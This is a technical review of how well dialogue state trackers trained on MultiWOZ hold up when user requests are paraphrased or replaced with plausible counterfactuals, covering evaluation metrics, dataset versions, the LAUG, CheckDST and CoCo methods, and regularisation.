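# Robustness of dialogue models to paraphrased and counterfactual user requests, and whether regularisation helps

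## What must a dialogue model recover from a user's words, and what counts as robust?

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that helps a person complete a specific job, such as booking a table or ordering a taxi, through conversation. To do that, it has to turn free-form language into something a database can search. *Dialogue state tracking* is keeping a record of what the user has asked for and updating it each turn, and a *tracker* is a model that does this. The rest of the system acts on the record, so if the tracker records the wrong part of town, the database returns the wrong restaurants, even if the system's reply is fluent.

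An *intent* is what the user wants to do, such as find a restaurant. A *slot* is a named detail of the request, and a *value* is its content. In restaurant-area = centre, the slot is "restaurant-area" and the value is "centre". The *belief state* is the set of slot-value pairs the user has expressed so far. *Do you follow me?*, a survey of the field by Jacqmin, Rojas-Barahona and Favre (2022), also describes two special values, "none" for a slot the user has not specified and "don't care" for one where the user has no preference.

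### A booking, turn by turn

Suppose a visitor asks for a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre. The intent is to find a restaurant, and the request gives values for three slots (price, cuisine and area). The system suggests Lantern House. The visitor agrees and asks for a table for two at 18:00. The visitor then introduces a new intent by asking for a taxi from the station to the restaurant, arriving in time for the booking. Finally, the visitor remembers a third guest and asks to make it a table for three.

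| Turn | Update from this turn | Belief state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | restaurant-area = centre, restaurant-food = italian, restaurant-price = cheap | those 3 pairs |
| 2 | restaurant-name = lantern house, restaurant-people = 2, restaurant-time = 18:00 | the 3 earlier pairs and these 3 |
| 3 | taxi-departure = station, taxi-destination = lantern house, taxi-arrival = 18:00 | the 6 earlier pairs and these 3 |
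| 4 | restaurant-people = 3 | the same 9 slots, with 3 people in place of 2 |

Much of this requires more than copying the user's words. At turn 2, the user doesn't say the restaurant's name because the system already has. At turn 3, the destination and arrival time come from slots filled earlier in a different domain (a topic area such as restaurants or taxis). At turn 4, the model must overwrite one value and leave eight others unchanged.

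### Why one wrong slot fails the whole turn

The standard score is *joint goal accuracy*, the share of turns on which every slot in the predicted belief state is right:

joint goal accuracy = (turns on which predicted state = correct state) ÷ (all turns)

There is no partial credit. Suppose a tracker misses "cheap" at turn 1, never adds it later, and gets everything else right. Its state is one pair short on all four turns, so it scores 0%. *Slot accuracy* marks each slot separately, so with 30 possible slots, the same tracker has 29 right on every turn and scores 96.7%. Suppose instead that the tracker catches "cheap" but misses the party size at turn 2. It fails turns 2 and 3 but recovers at turn 4, because the user happens to restate the number, so it gets two of the four turns right and scores 50%.

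Errors persist partly because the correct state is cumulative, so a pair missed at turn 1 is still missing at turn 4 unless the tracker adds it later. Some trackers change a slot only when they detect a new value for it, and users seldom repeat themselves. Others rebuild the whole state from the conversation at each turn, so they can correct an earlier error, but the words that caused it are still in the input.

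In *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022) measured how common this is. They ran the tracker SOM-DST on 999 test conversations, and 642 ended in a wrong state. The first error usually came near the beginning. Only 59 of the 642 returned to a correct state at some point, which the researchers attributed to coincidence or disputable labels.

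Whether joint goal accuracy is too harsh depends on what it is used for. Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, work through a six-turn conversation in which the tracker misses a hotel's area and star rating at the third turn. Joint goal accuracy is 33.33%, while slot accuracy is 94.44%. They consider slot accuracy the worse guide, since a tracker that predicts nothing would get about 81% on the usual test data. They propose giving partial credit, 1 − exp(−λx), to a turn whose only fault is an error made x turns earlier, where λ sets how quickly the penalty fades. With λ = 0.5, the same conversation scores 46.33%. When 11 people rated 100 conversations, the new score correlated with their satisfaction at 0.37 and joint goal accuracy at 0.33. This is only a small gain, and joint goal accuracy has remained the standard.

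Because the metric is so strict, it can hide errors caused by rewording. Suppose a tester rewords the fifth utterance of a conversation and scores the full belief state. If the tracker has had a slot wrong since the second utterance, it fails that turn with either wording, so the score doesn't reveal any new errors the rewording caused.

### MultiWOZ and its versions

Most of the controlled evidence on robustness dates from 2019 to 2022 and uses a single dataset, *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018). It contains 10,438 written conversations, with 115,434 turns in all, between pairs of crowd workers. One worker played a tourist with a list of goals, and the other played a clerk with a searchable database. The clerk entered the tourist's wishes in a web form, and those entries became the belief-state labels. The conversations cover seven domains (restaurants, hotels, attractions,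 taxis, trains, hospitals and police), and 7,032 of them span more than one. Tracking research generally drops hospitals and police, which have few conversations, leaving 30 slots with over 4,500 possible values.

The team randomly set aside 1,000 conversations for development and 1,000 for testing. The test set therefore comes from the same pool of workers, the same kind of goal list and the same database as the training data, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model can handle users who talk differently.

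Clerks in a hurry also made mistakes, and four teams have since published corrections:

- Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *MultiWOZ 2.1*, changed over 32% of the state labels across 40% of turns. They fixed typos, values entered a turn too late and values the clerk forgot.
- Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *MultiWOZ 2.2*, fixed errors in 17.3% of utterances and allowed several correct forms of a value, so that "18:00" and "6pm" can both count. They list eight domains, because they include buses.
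- Han, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *MultiWOZ 2.3*, corrected the labels for what each utterance does (informing, requesting and so on) and marked phrases that refer back to earlier values. Taxi departures and destinations make up about 46% of those references.
- Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021), in *MultiWOZ 2.4*, corrected only the development and test labels, touching more than 41% of those turns, and deliberately left the training labels noisy.

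Ye and colleagues also compared two trackers across all the versions. TRADE generates values, while SUMBT picks them from a fixed list.

| Version | TRADE, joint goal accuracy (%) | SUMBT, joint goal accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 48.62 | 48.81 |
| 2.1 | 45.60 | 49.01 |
| 2.2 | 46.60 | 49.70 |
| 2.3 | 49.20 | 52.90 |
| 2.4 | 55.05 | 61.86 |

TRADE gained more than nine points between versions 2.1 and 2.4 with the same design and training labels. The order of trackers can change too: TripPy beat SOM-DST by about four points on 2.1 but lost to it by two on 2.4. Scores on different versions are therefore not comparable, and even scores on the same version should be compared with care. TripPy's developers reported 55.3% on version 2.1. Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) got 61.3% for it on the same version in *CoCo*, where they ran the outputs of three trackers through another tracker's clean-up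 script before scoring.

The warning still applies, because the benchmark is still in use. *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) says that MultiWOZ underpins much of current progress. *Beyond More Context* (2025), which tests large language models on version 2.4, and *ESAinsTOD* (2026) both define joint goal accuracy the old way. *GEM* (2026) reports 65.19% on version 2.2, against 38.43% for the best end-to-end large language model approach in its comparison. A reader who overlooked the difference in versions could compare that 65.19% with the 73.62% that an older tracker, STAR, reached on version 2.4 and wrongly conclude that performance had declined.

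### Three ways to find a value

Older trackers chose each value from a fixed list, so they failed when a user asked for a new restaurant that wasn't on it. The trackers that appear often in the robustness literature avoid the list in different ways.

**TripPy** (Heck, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2020) copies values into slots. A pretrained language encoder (BERT) turns the current turn and the conversation so far into vectors. For each slot, a small classifier called a slot gate then leaves the slot alone, marks it "don't care", or calls one of three copying mechanisms. The first marks the start and end of a value in the user's own words, such as "18:00". The second takes a value the system has just offered, which is how restaurant-name becomes Lantern House. The third takes a value from another slot, which is how the taxi gets its destination. (Yes-or-no slots, such as hotel parking, have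 their own gate.) With the first mechanism alone, working on single turns, joint goal accuracy on version 2.1 was 42.63%. Using all three raised it to 49.23%, and adding conversation history and further refinements raised it to 55.29%. When the gate finds nothing new for a slot, the old value stays, even if it is wrong.

**TRADE** generates each value word by word, mixing two sources. Wu, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, have the model compute, at every step, one probability distribution over its whole vocabulary and another over the words in the recent conversation. It then blends them:

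P(word) = g × P_vocabulary(word) + (1 − g) × P_conversation(word)

The network recomputes the weight g, which is between 0 and 1, at each step. If g is 0.3, and "italian" has probability 0.2 in the vocabulary and 0.9 in the conversation, its blended probability is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69. An unfamiliar restaurant name can still be chosen, because the model can copy it from the conversation even when it isn't in the vocabulary. TRADE also has a slot gate that determines whether a slot gets a generated value, "none" or "don't care".

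**SimpleTOD** writes the belief state out as text. In *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020) further trained GPT-2, a general-purpose language model, to continue a conversation with a list of entries such as "restaurant area centre". It has no gate or separate copying mechanism; a slot stays empty if the model writes no entry for it. Because the model rewrites the whole list at each turn from the full conversation, it sometimes corrects an earlier mistake when later turns add context. It depends heavily on the format of its input. Without the markers that separate user from system and close each segment, joint goal accuracy fell from 55.76% to 16.79%.

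### Two demands on a robust tracker

Users will not word their requests as the crowd workers did, nor ask for the same things. Both are cases of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets later, but they call for opposite behaviour. A *paraphrase* is a rewording that leaves the correct belief state unchanged. A *counterfactual utterance* is something different that the user could plausibly have said at that point, with a correspondingly different correct belief state. Here is the booking request from turn 2, altered both ways:

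| Version | What the user says | Correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "A table for two at 18:00, please." | people = 2, time = 18:00 |
| Paraphrase | "Could you book the two of us in for 18:00?" | people = 2, time = 18:00 |
| Counterfactual, new values | "A table for five at 19:30, please." | people = 5, time = 19:30 |
| Counterfactual, different slots | "A table for two on Friday, please." | people = 2, day = friday |

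The tracker must give the same answer for the paraphrase as for the original request. When a counterfactual changes part of the request, the tracker must update the matching part of its answer and nothing else, so it must keep the centre, the Italian food and the low price from turn 1.

A tracker that handles paraphrases may still fail on counterfactuals, and vice versa. A tracker that answers "two people, 18:00" whenever it detects a restaurant booking would be right on the original and any paraphrase, but wrong on both counterfactuals. One that reacts to every change of wording may get the new values right but fail on the paraphrase. Giving the same answer to the original and the paraphrase isn't enough either, since both answers can be wrong. Li and colleagues found that TRADE's joint goal accuracy fell from 49.4% to 18.6% on their hardest counterfactual conversations.

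Some of a model's apparent sensitivity to paraphrasing can come from the labels. If the user says "six in the evening" instead of "18:00", the request is unchanged, but a model that copies the user's phrase scores an error if "18:00" is the only accepted answer.

### Regularisation and data augmentation

*Regularisation* is a constraint or noise that developers add to training to discourage a model from memorising the training data. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, so that the model cannot lean on any single feature. Input noise hides or corrupts some of the words. Early stopping ends training when the score on the development set stops improving. A *consistency penalty* adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

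total loss = task loss + λ × (difference between the model's treatment of two related inputs)

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty suits a pair of paraphrases because their answers should agree. Applying the same penalty to the final answers for an utterance and its counterfactual would push the model towards ignoring the words that change the correct answer.

*Data augmentation* adds altered or generated examples to the training data, each with its correct label. It can supply cases the original data lacks, such as a sentence in which a user names both a cuisine and a party size. Dropout cannot do that, because it only limits what the model takes from the examples it already has. *Robust Dialogue State Tracking with Weak Supervision and Sparse Data* (Heck, Lubis and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction, presenting input noise as a less resource-intensive alternative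 to augmentation for keeping a tracker from memorising values in their contexts.

Some methods involve both data augmentation and regularisation. A consistency penalty on paraphrases requires a set of paraphrases, and hiding random words amounts to training on altered sentences with their original labels. When an experiment combines new examples with a penalty, researchers cannot attribute the gain to the penalty unless they also test the new examples alone.

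The standard trackers already used regularisation. Wu and colleagues' published training recipe for TRADE, which fell to 18.6%, included dropout at a rate of 0.2 and random masking of input words. TripPy's developers used 30% dropout on the encoder's output and early stopping.

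## How much accuracy is lost when the user says the same thing in other words?

Published estimates range from almost no loss to the loss of most of the accuracy. In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy fell from 87.1% to 29.2% on reworded requests. A year later, Li and colleagues found that machine-made paraphrases lowered the accuracy of three trackers by at most 2 points. These results can both be correct because the first team kept only paraphrases that changed the model's chosen intent, while the second kept only those that preserved the exact wording of every slot value. Two later studies used much heavier rewording, and their results differ mainly because they scored different things.

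### Keeping only the paraphrases that changed the model's answer

Einolghozati and colleagues at Facebook studied single requests about weather and alarms. Given "What's the weather in Sydney today", the model had to choose one of 11 intents and tag "Sydney" as the location slot and "today" as the date slot. They trained a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence in both directions, on about 25,000 requests with dropout of 0.3. It got the intent and every slot right on 87.1% of about 7,000 ordinary test requests.

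The team made paraphrases in two ways. *Back-translation* machine-translates a sentence into another language and back, which usually changes the wording. They used Czech and Spanish, with two translation systems for Czech, and took the five best results for each sentence. The other method used a noisy autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into numbers, adds noise to them, and reconstructs a variation of the sentence from the result. These variations differed more from the original sentence than the back-translations did and were more often meaningless.

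The team then ran the model on all these sentences and sampled only from those where its predicted intent differed from the one for the original. For example, the prediction changed when "restart alarm for school" became "reboot school alarm", and when "are the roads icy" became "are there icy roads". Two people relabelled each sampled sentence, a third settled disagreements, and they removed meaningless or ambiguous sentences.

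On this set the model's score ranged from 21.4% on the Spanish back-translations to 34.2% on one of the two Czech sets, with an average of 29.2%. That figure doesn't estimate how often the model fails on ordinary paraphrases. If a model gives two different intents to two sentences that mean the same thing, at least one of the answers must be wrong, so the selection itself guaranteed a low score. To get an ordinary failure rate, one would also need to know what share of all the paraphrases changed the intent. Call that share f:

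accuracy on all paraphrases = 29.2% × f + (accuracy on the paraphrases that kept the intent) × (1 − f)

Suppose the model scores its usual 87.1% on paraphrases that keep the intent. If 5% of paraphrases change the intent, accuracy on all paraphrases is 84.2%, a loss of about 3 points. If 20% do, accuracy is 75.5%. Einolghozati and colleagues expected genuine failures to be rare, so they filtered the paraphrases to avoid labelling thousands of harmless sentences by hand.

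The score is above zero partly because some of the "paraphrases" changed the request. A translation system may treat "cancel the alarm" and "pause the alarm" as equivalent, but they are different intents in this dataset, so the model was right to change its answer and is scored as correct under the fresh labels. These examples don't test paraphrasing in the strict sense, where the correct answer stays the same.

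The set is more useful for testing whether the failures are specific to one training run. The team combined the decisions of five copies of the model, which differed in their starting weights, the order of the training data and the dropout pattern. If each copy failed at random on different sentences, the other four should have outvoted it on many of them. The combined model scored only 31.2%, a gain of 2 points, so the copies seem to share most of the failures. The team also used these sentences as a hard test of possible remedies, including a consistency penalty, which a later section examines.

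### Keeping only the paraphrases that preserved the slot values

Li and colleagues needed a paraphrase test as a point of comparison for their counterfactual conversations. They applied it to TRADE, SimpleTOD and TripPy on MultiWOZ 2.1. Their method was also back-translation, this time through German:

1. Translate the user's utterance into German, keeping the K most likely translations.
2. Translate each of those back into English, again keeping K, which gives K² candidates (25 if K is 5).
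3. Rank the candidates by the translation systems' combined confidence in the two steps.
4. Reject any candidate that has lost a slot value the user supplied.
5. If no candidate passes, keep the original utterance.

Turns where the user adds nothing to the belief state keep their original wording too.

Several of these steps make the test easier. High-confidence translations tend to stay close to the original sentence. The filter in step 4 keeps times and names in the form used in the labels, but real users vary how they give them. The fallback in step 5 leaves an unknown share of the test unchanged. If half the turns had kept their original wording, an overall loss of 2 points would mean a loss of 4 points on the turns that changed.

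TRADE scored 49.4% on the original test, but 13.8 of those percentage points came from turns where the user gave no new information. The paraphrases could therefore affect only the other 35.6 points.

Li and colleagues also replaced only the latest user utterance and left the earlier conversation as the crowd workers wrote it. A tracker given a reworded fifth turn therefore still had the first four in familiar wording, whereas a real user with an unusual way of talking would talk that way from the start. The result is good evidence that trackers tolerate light rewording of one utterance when the values stay intact, but weak evidence about more extensive rewording.

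### Rewriting three-quarters of the words

*Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) introduces LAUG, a toolkit that alters user utterances by paraphrasing them, changing individual words, simulating speech recognition errors, or adding the hesitations and self-corrections of spoken language.

LAUG's paraphraser works from the *dialogue act* of the user's sentence, a structured label for what an utterance does, such as informing the system that a train's destination is Cambridge and its arrival time is 20:45. SC-GPT, a language model that LAUG's developers further trained on the dialogue dataset, writes a new sentence from that label. Because it isn't editing the user's sentence, it is less likely to keep the original wording.

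People also leave things out once the topic is clear. A user who has already asked for a train may say only "Yes, to Cambridge, and I would like to arrive by 20:45." To reproduce this, the team marked the label when a user first raised a topic. The model learned to write longer sentences for marked labels (about 16 words and punctuation marks on average) and shorter ones for the rest (about 13).

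The team then restored any garbled slot values in the paraphrases and discarded paraphrases that had lost or added information. On MultiWOZ, the process changed 74.4% of the words and 13.3% of the slot values. People who checked a sample of 1,000 paraphrases judged 97.1% of the utterances appropriate and 97.7% of the labels correct. A few points of any measured drop in accuracy could therefore come from faulty test items.

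Liu and colleagues tested how well models recover the dialogue act of the latest user utterance, with the two preceding utterances as context. They scored the models with *F1*, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 gives partial credit, unlike joint goal accuracy. If an utterance contains three pieces of information and the model finds two of them without adding anything false, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

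The researchers compared two kinds of model. *Classifiers* choose intents from a list and tag the words that fill each slot, while *generators* write out the whole dialogue act as a sequence. The researchers trained each on the original data and averaged the results over five runs. They used two datasets, MultiWOZ 2.3 (8,438 training conversations) and Frames (1,095).

| Model | Kind | MultiWOZ, original F1 | MultiWOZ, paraphrased F1 | Points lost, MultiWOZ | Points lost, Frames |
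|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | classifier | 91.33 | 87.20 | 4.13 | 4.57 |
| BERT | classifier | 93.40 | 88.51 | 4.89 | 4.25 |
| ToD-BERT | classifier | 93.28 | 88.95 | 4.33 | 4.42 |
| CopyNet | generator | 90.97 | 87.40 | 3.57 | 6.43 |
| GPT-2 | generator | 91.53 | 88.23 | 3.30 | 5.93 |

Paraphrasing lowered BERT's score by 4.89 points. BERT was already 6.60 points short of a perfect score, so its shortfall grew by about three-quarters, to 11.49 points. In one example, the user in the original request was leaving from Leicester and "should arrive in Cambridge by 13:45". The paraphrase began "Departing from Leicester and going to Cambridge" and gave the arrival time in a second sentence. MILU, BERT and GPT-2 identified all the details in the paraphrase, but CopyNet missed the destination.

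The losses may be larger with real users. SC-GPT was trained on the same datasets, so its paraphrases probably resemble the crowd workers' sentences more than a real user's would. Scores fell much further when the team recorded people speaking their own versions of the requests, but those recordings added speech-recognition errors to the unfamiliar wording. A later section discusses the recordings.

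A small loss on single utterances can also become a large one in dialogue state tracking, because errors carry forward. If each reworded turn has an independent 5% chance of causing an error that the tracker never corrects, then after five such turns, 22.6% of belief states (1 − 0.95⁵) will contain an error caused by rewording.

### Counting the turns that survive rewording

Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *CheckDST*, applied LAUG's paraphrases to dialogue state tracking. They argued that comparing a tracker's accuracy on the original test with its accuracy on the paraphrases isn't enough, because the two figures may come from different turns. Their alternative is *consistent joint goal accuracy*:

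consistent joint goal accuracy = (turns right on both the original and the altered version) ÷ (all turns)

Suppose a tracker is tested on 1,000 turns and a paraphrase of each. It is right on 550 of the originals, 530 of the paraphrases, and both versions of 430 turns.

| | Right on the paraphrase | Wrong on the paraphrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 430 | 120 | 550 |
| Wrong on the original | 100 | 350 | 450 |
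| Total | 530 | 470 | 1,000 |

Ordinary accuracy falls from 55.0% to 53.0% when requests are reworded. This 2-point drop understates the effect of rewording, which changes whether the tracker is right on 220 of every 1,000 turns. The tracker loses 120 turns that it had right and gains 100 that it had wrong, so the gains nearly cancel the losses in the average. Those gains don't help a user whose booking fails because of a particular phrase.

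Consistent accuracy here is 43.0%. It can't exceed the lower of the two ordinary scores, 53.0%, because a tracker can't be right on both versions of a turn more often than it is right on the harder version. The paper's appendix wrongly gives a limit of 0.75 for a tracker that scores 0.8 on the originals and 0.6 on the altered versions. The correct limit is 0.6.

The 12-point gap between 55.0% and 43.0% counts the turns that rewording broke but not the turns it fixed, so it is not the net drop in accuracy. Consistent accuracy also depends on how accurate the tracker was on the original requests. A tracker that was right on 430 originals and on the same 430 paraphrases would also score 43.0%, even though rewording broke none of its right answers. Dividing consistent accuracy by original accuracy separates the effect of rewording from the tracker's initial accuracy. In the example, 430 ÷ 550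 gives 78.2%, the share of the tracker's right answers that stayed right after rewording.

*CheckDST*, later published as *Know Thy Strengths*, defines the measure in two ways. Its appendix gives the formula above, which divides by all turns. The main text divides by only the turns that the tracker got right in at least one form. In the example, this second definition gives 430 ÷ (430 + 120 + 100), or 66.2%, for the same behaviour. Scores under the two definitions therefore can't be compared directly.

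TripPy scored 61.7% on the original MultiWOZ 2.3 test, and BART-DST, which writes out the belief state with a pretrained language model called BART, scored 61.1%. Their consistent accuracy under paraphrase differed by more than 18 points. By the main text's definition, this is the share of turns a model got right in both wordings, out of those it got right in at least one. TripPy scored 54.7% and BART-DST 73.1%.

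TripPy's result also looks very different from the loss of at most 2 points that Li and colleagues found for the same tracker. This is partly because the 45.3% counts turns that rewording fixed as well as turns it broke, so the net drop may be much smaller. Cho and colleagues also used much heavier paraphrases. They considered the earlier back-translations shallow and wanted paraphrases that changed more than half of a sentence's words or their order. They also compared whole dialogue histories, so the wording could differ in earlier turns as well as in the latest one.

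### Good with new wording, bad with new names

Cho and colleagues compared five trackers. Besides paraphrases, they also tested disfluent speech generated by the LAUG toolkit, such as a user asking to leave from "london no i meant cambridge". LAUG adds fillers, repetitions, false starts and corrections at rates drawn from recorded telephone conversations. This increases the word count by about 30% without changing the correct answer.

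The comparison also includes unseen names. The team replaced place names with random strings of the same length, turning "cambridge" into "mbadgceir" in both the conversation and the label. This tests whether a tracker takes the name from the conversation or repeats one from training. It isn't a paraphrase, because the correct answer changes with the name.

The last three columns of the table show the share of turns that were right in both forms, out of those that were right in at least one. All figures are medians over five training runs.

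| Tracker | How it finds values | Joint goal accuracy, original (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Disfluency (%) | Unseen names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | copies or classifies | 61.7 | 54.7 | 45.2 | 70.9 |
| ConvBERT-DG | copies or classifies | 62.2 | 54.6 | 44.1 | 70.9 |
| BART-DST | generates | 61.1 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 30.3 |
| MUPPET | generates | 60.0 | 76.8 | 70.0 | 10.1 |
| PrefineDST | generates | 61.9 | 73.5 | 68.8 | 22.6 |

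The five trackers score within about 2 points of one another on the original test, but the generators are roughly 20 points more consistent than the others under paraphrase and do far worse with unfamiliar names. When BART-DST filled a name slot on the original test, the name appeared somewhere in the conversation 95.1% of the time. With scrambled names, that fell to 68.2%, so it often supplied names that nobody had mentioned. TripPy scored 100% on both tests because it copies names from the conversation.

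Random strings are a harder test than real but unfamiliar restaurant names. The team considered using real names from another dialogue dataset but decided against it because some trackers had already been trained on it and would have had an advantage.

More pretraining did not produce a tracker that handled both paraphrases and unseen names well. ConvBERT-DG has TripPy's design, but its language encoder was first trained on more than 70 million conversations, and its paraphrase score is almost the same as TripPy's. MUPPET, a BART model first trained on over 50 other language tasks, was the most consistent under paraphrase and the least consistent with unseen names. The team built PrefineDST to address these weaknesses. Before being trained to track conversations, it was trained to judge whether pairs of sentences or questions meant the same thing, to copy text and to resolve references. It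 scored 73.5% under paraphrase against BART-DST's 73.1%, a difference well within the variation between training runs, so learning to recognise paraphrases apparently did little to make the tracker treat them alike.

### Are classifiers or generators sturdier?

Liu and colleagues concluded that classifiers are more robust than generators. Cho and colleagues concluded that generators are more robust to changes in wording, using the same toolkit's paraphrases. The contradiction is partly a result of averaging. Liu and colleagues were summarising all four of LAUG's alterations, and on MultiWOZ their own paraphrase scores point the other way. The two generators lost 3.3 and 3.6 points, while the three classifiers lost between 4.1 and 4.9. The generators' overall record suffered from the other alterations:

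| F1 points lost on MultiWOZ | MILU | BERT | ToD-BERT | CopyNet | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to individual words | 3.07 | 2.44 | 2.01 | 5.72 | 6.18 |
| Simulated speech recognition | 13.35 | 11.05 | 12.12 | 19.91 | 10.79 |
| Disfluency | 7.66 | 7.42 | 6.10 | 13.31 | 7.20 |

Some of the changes to individual words replace slot values with ones the model has never seen. GPT-2's large loss of accuracy on word changes would fit CheckDST's finding that generators handle unseen names poorly. The large losses from speech errors and disfluency occurred mainly in CopyNet, which was not pretrained. GPT-2, which was pretrained, was about as robust to both as the classifiers.

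Averaging doesn't explain everything, because generators have an advantage of around 20 points in CheckDST but only about one point of F1 on LAUG's paraphrases of MultiWOZ. The difference in task probably accounts for much of this. Liu and colleagues scored each utterance separately, with partial credit, whereas a tracker must get the whole accumulated belief state right. If TripPy misses a reworded value, the value stays missing until the user repeats it. BART-DST rewrites the entire state at every turn, so it has further chances to find the value.

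The labels may also favour generators. The project's code page, *Official repo for CheckDST from Know Thy Strengths*, notes typing errors in some of the conversations and slot labels in LAUG's version of MultiWOZ, so the team scored the trackers against the original MultiWOZ 2.3 labels. If a paraphrase misspells a restaurant's name, a tracker that copies the name exactly will be marked wrong, while a generator may still write the usual spelling it learned in training, a tendency that hurts it on unseen names. Cho and colleagues' scores don't separate the effect of these misspellings from a real failure to understand the new wording.

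The amount of training data matters too. On Frames, which is much smaller than MultiWOZ, Liu and colleagues found the reverse order, with generators losing about 6 points to paraphrasing and classifiers about 4.4. When Cho and colleagues trained on only 50 single-topic conversations from each of five domains, the paraphrase gap between TripPy (75.3%) and BART-DST (76.2%) almost disappeared. They suggest that the two kinds of model may overfit differently when trained on the full dataset. But the test conversations were also single-topic, with fewer slots to carry forward, so accumulated errors could explain the result equally well.

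Neither team compared classifying with generating while holding everything else fixed. As Cho and colleagues acknowledge, both of their copying trackers build on BERT and all three generators build on BART, so the pretrained model could be responsible for the difference. Small design choices can matter as much as the kind of model. Liu and colleagues had the classifiers predict either the intent first and the slots second, or both together. Switching to predicting both together cut MILU's average loss across the four alterations from 7.05 points to 2.61, though its score on the original test also fell, from 91.33 to 85.52. The same switch raised BERT's average loss from 6.45 points to 8.61.

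The evidence therefore supports conclusions about particular trackers more than about classifiers and generators in general. After full training on MultiWOZ, the BART-based generators handled rewording better than the BERT-based copying trackers did, but handled unfamiliar names worse. Finding out why would take an experiment that gave both methods the same pretrained model and accepted every reasonable spelling of a value as correct.

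## What happens when the user makes a different but plausible request?

Accuracy falls much more than it does under light paraphrasing. Li and colleagues showed this with CoCo (controllable counterfactuals), a method that replaces one user utterance with a different request and works out the new correct belief state. Their hardest set of new requests lowered TRADE's joint goal accuracy by 30.8 points, whereas their back-translated paraphrases lowered no tracker's accuracy by more than 2. Unfamiliar values, such as new hotel names and date formats, probably explain much of the loss, but the experiments don't fully separate their effect from that of unusual slot combinations.

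### How little is new in the ordinary test

Trackers' joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ rose from 15.8% in 2018 to 55.7% in 2020. Li and colleagues suspected that these scores overstated how well trackers would handle new requests, because the test contains few of them. They checked seven slots that hold the names of attractions, hotels and restaurants or the endpoints of taxi and train journeys. For these slots, 94.5% to 99.6% of the values in the development and test sets also occur in the training data, so a tracker could do well by remembering names.

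Some names are also far more common than others. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, found that Cambridge is the destination in about half of the dataset's conversations about trains. If all 13 destinations were equally common, each would account for less than 8%. The test set is similarly skewed, so a tracker that defaults to "cambridge" when the user hasn't named a destination will often be right.

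Slots also appear together in nearly the same proportions in training and test data. The table below shows how often each of five other slots appears in utterances where a user gives the size of a restaurant party. The last column gives these frequencies for requests generated by CoCo.

| Slot mentioned alongside party size | Training data (%) | Ordinary test (%) | CoCo test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
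| Booking day | 38.8 | 36.9 | 38.5 |
| Booking time | 39.2 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| Restaurant name | 16.4 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Food | 2.1 | 1.6 | 15.6 |
| Price range | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Asking for a Chinese restaurant for eight people is ordinary, but the test data contains almost no requests like it. The crowd workers followed assigned goals, which probably led them to choose a restaurant first and book it later.

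### Changing one turn, step by step

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who has already asked for a restaurant in the centre. The system asks about preferences, and the user replies, "It needs to serve British food and I'd like a reservation for 18:00." The update from this turn is food = British and time = 18:00. The full belief state also includes area = centre.

1. **Drop, change and add slots.** CoCo drops the booking time, changes British to Chinese, and adds a party of two. The new values come from a dictionary that lists the permitted values for each slot. A second dictionary lists which slots may join which others, and any added slot must be compatible with every slot still in the update. The new update is food = Chinese and people = 2.

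2. **Write candidate utterances.** A language model receives the system's question and the new update, and writes several possible replies. Li and colleagues built it by further training T5-small, a small pretrained model, on MultiWOZ 2.2. During training it learned to predict the real user's words by minimising

   loss = −Σ log P(next word | earlier words, system turn, update)

   The original user utterance is not part of the input, so the model writes a new sentence from scratch.

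3. **Remove faulty candidates.** One filter checks that the sentence contains every value that the user has to supply. The other is a classifier, built on BERT, that predicts which slots a turn mentions. It rejects a candidate if it detects a slot that isn't in the new update.

4. **Recompute the belief state.** CoCo removes the old update from the old belief state and applies the new one. Here that leaves area = centre, to which it adds food = Chinese and people = 2.

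The filters deal with three candidates as follows:

| Candidate | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to book a table at a Chinese restaurant." | omits the party size | rejected |
| "Sure. I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 2 people at 18:00." | adds a booking time | rejected |
| "Yes, I want to book a table for 2 at a Chinese restaurant." | none | accepted |

The second candidate shows why the classifier is necessary. Party size and booking time occur together so often in the training data that the generator tends to add a time that wasn't requested. If several candidates pass, CoCo keeps the generator's highest-ranked one, according to *CoCo-DST*, Salesforce's own account of the method.

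Step 4 can give the wrong answer when the user is revising an earlier value. Suppose a user who booked for two changes it to three. Removing the old update deletes "people = 3" from the belief state but doesn't restore "people = 2". If CoCo replaces the party size in the user's request with a day, the computed answer has no party size, and a tracker that correctly kept the party of two would be marked wrong.

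### Value substitution, CoCo and CoCo+

*Value substitution* is a simpler test that edits the user's sentence. In the example, it changes British to Chinese and 18:00 to 17:00 and keeps the other words. It replaces a value only if that value appears in the user's utterance and not in the system's preceding one. Otherwise, the user might accept a Chinese restaurant just after the system recommended a British one. It doesn't change values such as parking = yes, because the word "yes" may not appear in the conversation.

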